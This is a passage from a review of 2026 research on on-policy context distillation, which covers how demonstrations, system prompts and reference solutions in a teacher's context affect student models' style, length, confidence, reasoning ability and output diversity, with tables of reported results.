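On-policy versions have become common in 2026. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used one to build system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) into the weights. They report higher accuracy than the methods they compared it with, and less damage to other abilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations as the context. For each question, they gave the teacher an expert's response to the same question and asked it to answer in its own way, whereas the demonstrations in an ordinary few-shot prompt answer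 other questions.

### Properties that pass into the weights

The clearest evidence of transfer is that student models refer to prompt content they never saw. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, students sometimes began their answers with phrases such as "Following the example...", although they had seen no example. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only a question wrote about "the given solution". Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training, which did not lower accuracy. For a teacher that reads a document the student will not have, *GATES* (2026) describes the more direct remedy of discarding every teacher output that mentions the document. Neither remedy would remove a pattern that developers had not thought to look for.

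Response length also transfers from training data to students. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026), students' response length changed most when they were trained directly on a commercial model's responses, which averaged only 247 tokens. Their benchmark scores also fell substantially. When the researchers put the same responses in the teacher's context instead, the students' response length stayed fairly stable.

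Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, and a set of medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| Directly on the reference answers | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| On-policy, with the reference answers as demonstrations | 43.7% | 4,180 |

Short answers still shortened the student's responses when they were used as demonstrations, but much less, because the teacher reasoned in its usual way after reading them.

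The context can also change tone. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult maths problems, with varying amounts of help in the prompt. They counted uses of ten words that tend to express doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
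|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, and its score on the easier MATH500 test fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Training on 800 correct responses written without the solution lowered the scores only slightly, to 51.0% and 90.9%. Every answer in both datasets was correct, so a filter like STaR's would have kept them all. The responses written with the solution in view were more confident and also about one-sixth as long as the others, so this comparison does not show which difference caused the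 larger drop.

STaR's hints also reveal the right answer, yet they improved GPT-J. This may be because GPT-J scarcely reasoned before training, whereas Kim and colleagues' model depended on long reasoning with frequent checks that training could disrupt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of this research, describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which the same kind of context harmed reasoning models but helped ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Demonstrations that solve other problems do not reveal the answer, so they should make a teacher less overconfident than a solution does, though they can still give it an example of a brisk style.

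A demonstration can pass on a convention only if the teacher picks it up from the prompt. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a task in which the model must calculate in base 9. When the teacher's prompt contained only the final result, neither the teacher nor the student wrote the working in base 9 more than 4% of the time. The student also learned less than it did when the teacher saw a full reference response.

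There is less evidence on errors in demonstrations. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a prompt with either a correct solution or both a correct and a wrong one. They computed the cosine similarity between the update the teacher would cause in the student and the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. On BoolQ, adding the wrong solution lowered the average similarity from 0.047 to 0.019 for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 0.028 to 0.002 for one with 1.7 billion. But on the two harder of four AIME problems, the prompt that included the wrong solution had the highest similarity.

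The differences on BoolQ are about as large as their margins of error, four problems are very few, and the researchers did not train any student models. They also deliberately included the wrong solutions as a contrast to the correct ones, so an unnoticed mistake in a demonstration that the prompt presents as correct could have a different effect.

### Style, ability and where they overlap

Kim and colleagues' results show how a student can acquire a teacher's style without its ability. The teacher was right 98% of the time because its prompt contained the solution. A student can write briefly and confidently too, but it doesn't have the solution that made the teacher accurate. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* therefore distinguishes how much a context helps a model that can see it from how much the student improves when working without that context.

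Stronger teachers can cause a similar problem without any extra context. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training a Qwen student with 8 billion parameters on up to 80,000 responses from a teacher lowered its score on OJBench, a programming test, by 10.02%. In general, the student's score fell more when the teacher wrote more of the data. The exception was a method in which teacher and student wrote the data together, which improved the student on all four programming tests even when the teacher wrote up to 77.65% of the tokens. The student could therefore learn what the teacher knew, and the teacher's unfamiliar way of expressing it was probably part of the problem.

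Student models can also gain real ability from a teacher's context. Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Training directly on questions and answers gave 80% accuracy on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, while their on-policy method gave 98%. The method depends on how well the teacher uses its context. On science questions, it did worse than direct training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues had little success in training a model to reason at length if it did not already do so, which fits the earlier finding that long demonstrations from DeepSeek's R1 did not make ordinary Qwen models check their own work.

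Training that changes a model's style can also change its ability. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models each trained on 800 samples of their own reasoning, written without expressions of uncertainty. On the 2024 AIME, a reasoning model from DeepSeek then fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and Qwen3-14B-Base from 16.7% to 10.0%. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the second drop amounts to two questions, but all four models did worse. Words such as "wait" often mark the point where a model goes back and corrects itself, so they are not always just a matter of style.

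### Demonstrations over repeated rounds

When a developer trains a model on generated data and then uses it to generate more, small losses of variety can accumulate. Robert and Qader summarise the best-known account, by Shumailov and colleagues, in which rare outputs disappear first because a finite sample misses some of them, and the model eventually converges on a few typical ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this happens only when each generation of data replaces the real data, and that adding generated data to the real data keeps the error bounded. Human-written demonstrations in the prompt do not give the same protection as keeping real data in the training set, because they influence that set only through what the teacher model writes. STaR limits the accumulation by training the original model afresh in each round.

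The choice of demonstrations can speed up the narrowing. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which the teacher's demonstration was a randomly chosen correct solution from the student. After training, the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved on the first attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, so it had lost some of its less common ways of reaching an answer.

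An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even though every demonstration is correct. A model solves a type of problem by a common method 80% of the time and by a rare method the other 20%. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the method it shows by five, and after each round the student matches the teacher's average behaviour. The table gives the share of solutions that use the common method.

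| Round | Demonstrations drawn from the model's own solutions | Equal numbers of both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |

Random sampling favours the common solution method because most of the available demonstrations use it. Balancing the methods reverses the trend, but the developer first has to identify which method each solution uses. The same reasoning applies to Lee and colleagues' pipeline, which fed generated items back into the prompt, and may partly explain why it mattered how those items were chosen.

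### Experiments that change the examples and train students

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary only the ordinary demonstrations in the pipeline and then train students. One of the closest is *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied which examples GPT-4o saw in each round and trained students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On three reasoning tasks, GPT-4o received one example problem per call, wrote a new problem from it, and then solved the new problem in a separate call. The example could therefore influence the answer only through the new problem. A fourth task generated problems differently.

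Examples on which the student was least certain about its answer worked best overall. Across all four tasks, choosing examples at random required 33% to 100% more training data to match the best selection method. Methods that selected for variety did little better than random choice. The difficulty of a single example predicted little about the problem that GPT-4o wrote from it, but sets of harder examples produced sets of harder problems. Kessler and colleagues conclude that generated data takes on the properties of its examples in aggregate. They always used an example, so they did not measure the effect of including one.

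Other recent comparisons vary what the teacher knows about the problem at hand. Robert and Qader describe one by Yu and colleagues in which students scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark, when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step. In another comparison, by Kara and Ersoy, a critique that rewrote only the wrong steps of the student's reasoning led to a score 5.27 points higher than a reference solution did. Both results suggest that a teacher's context should show how to proceed rather than what result to reach, but neither study tested demonstrations taken from other problems.
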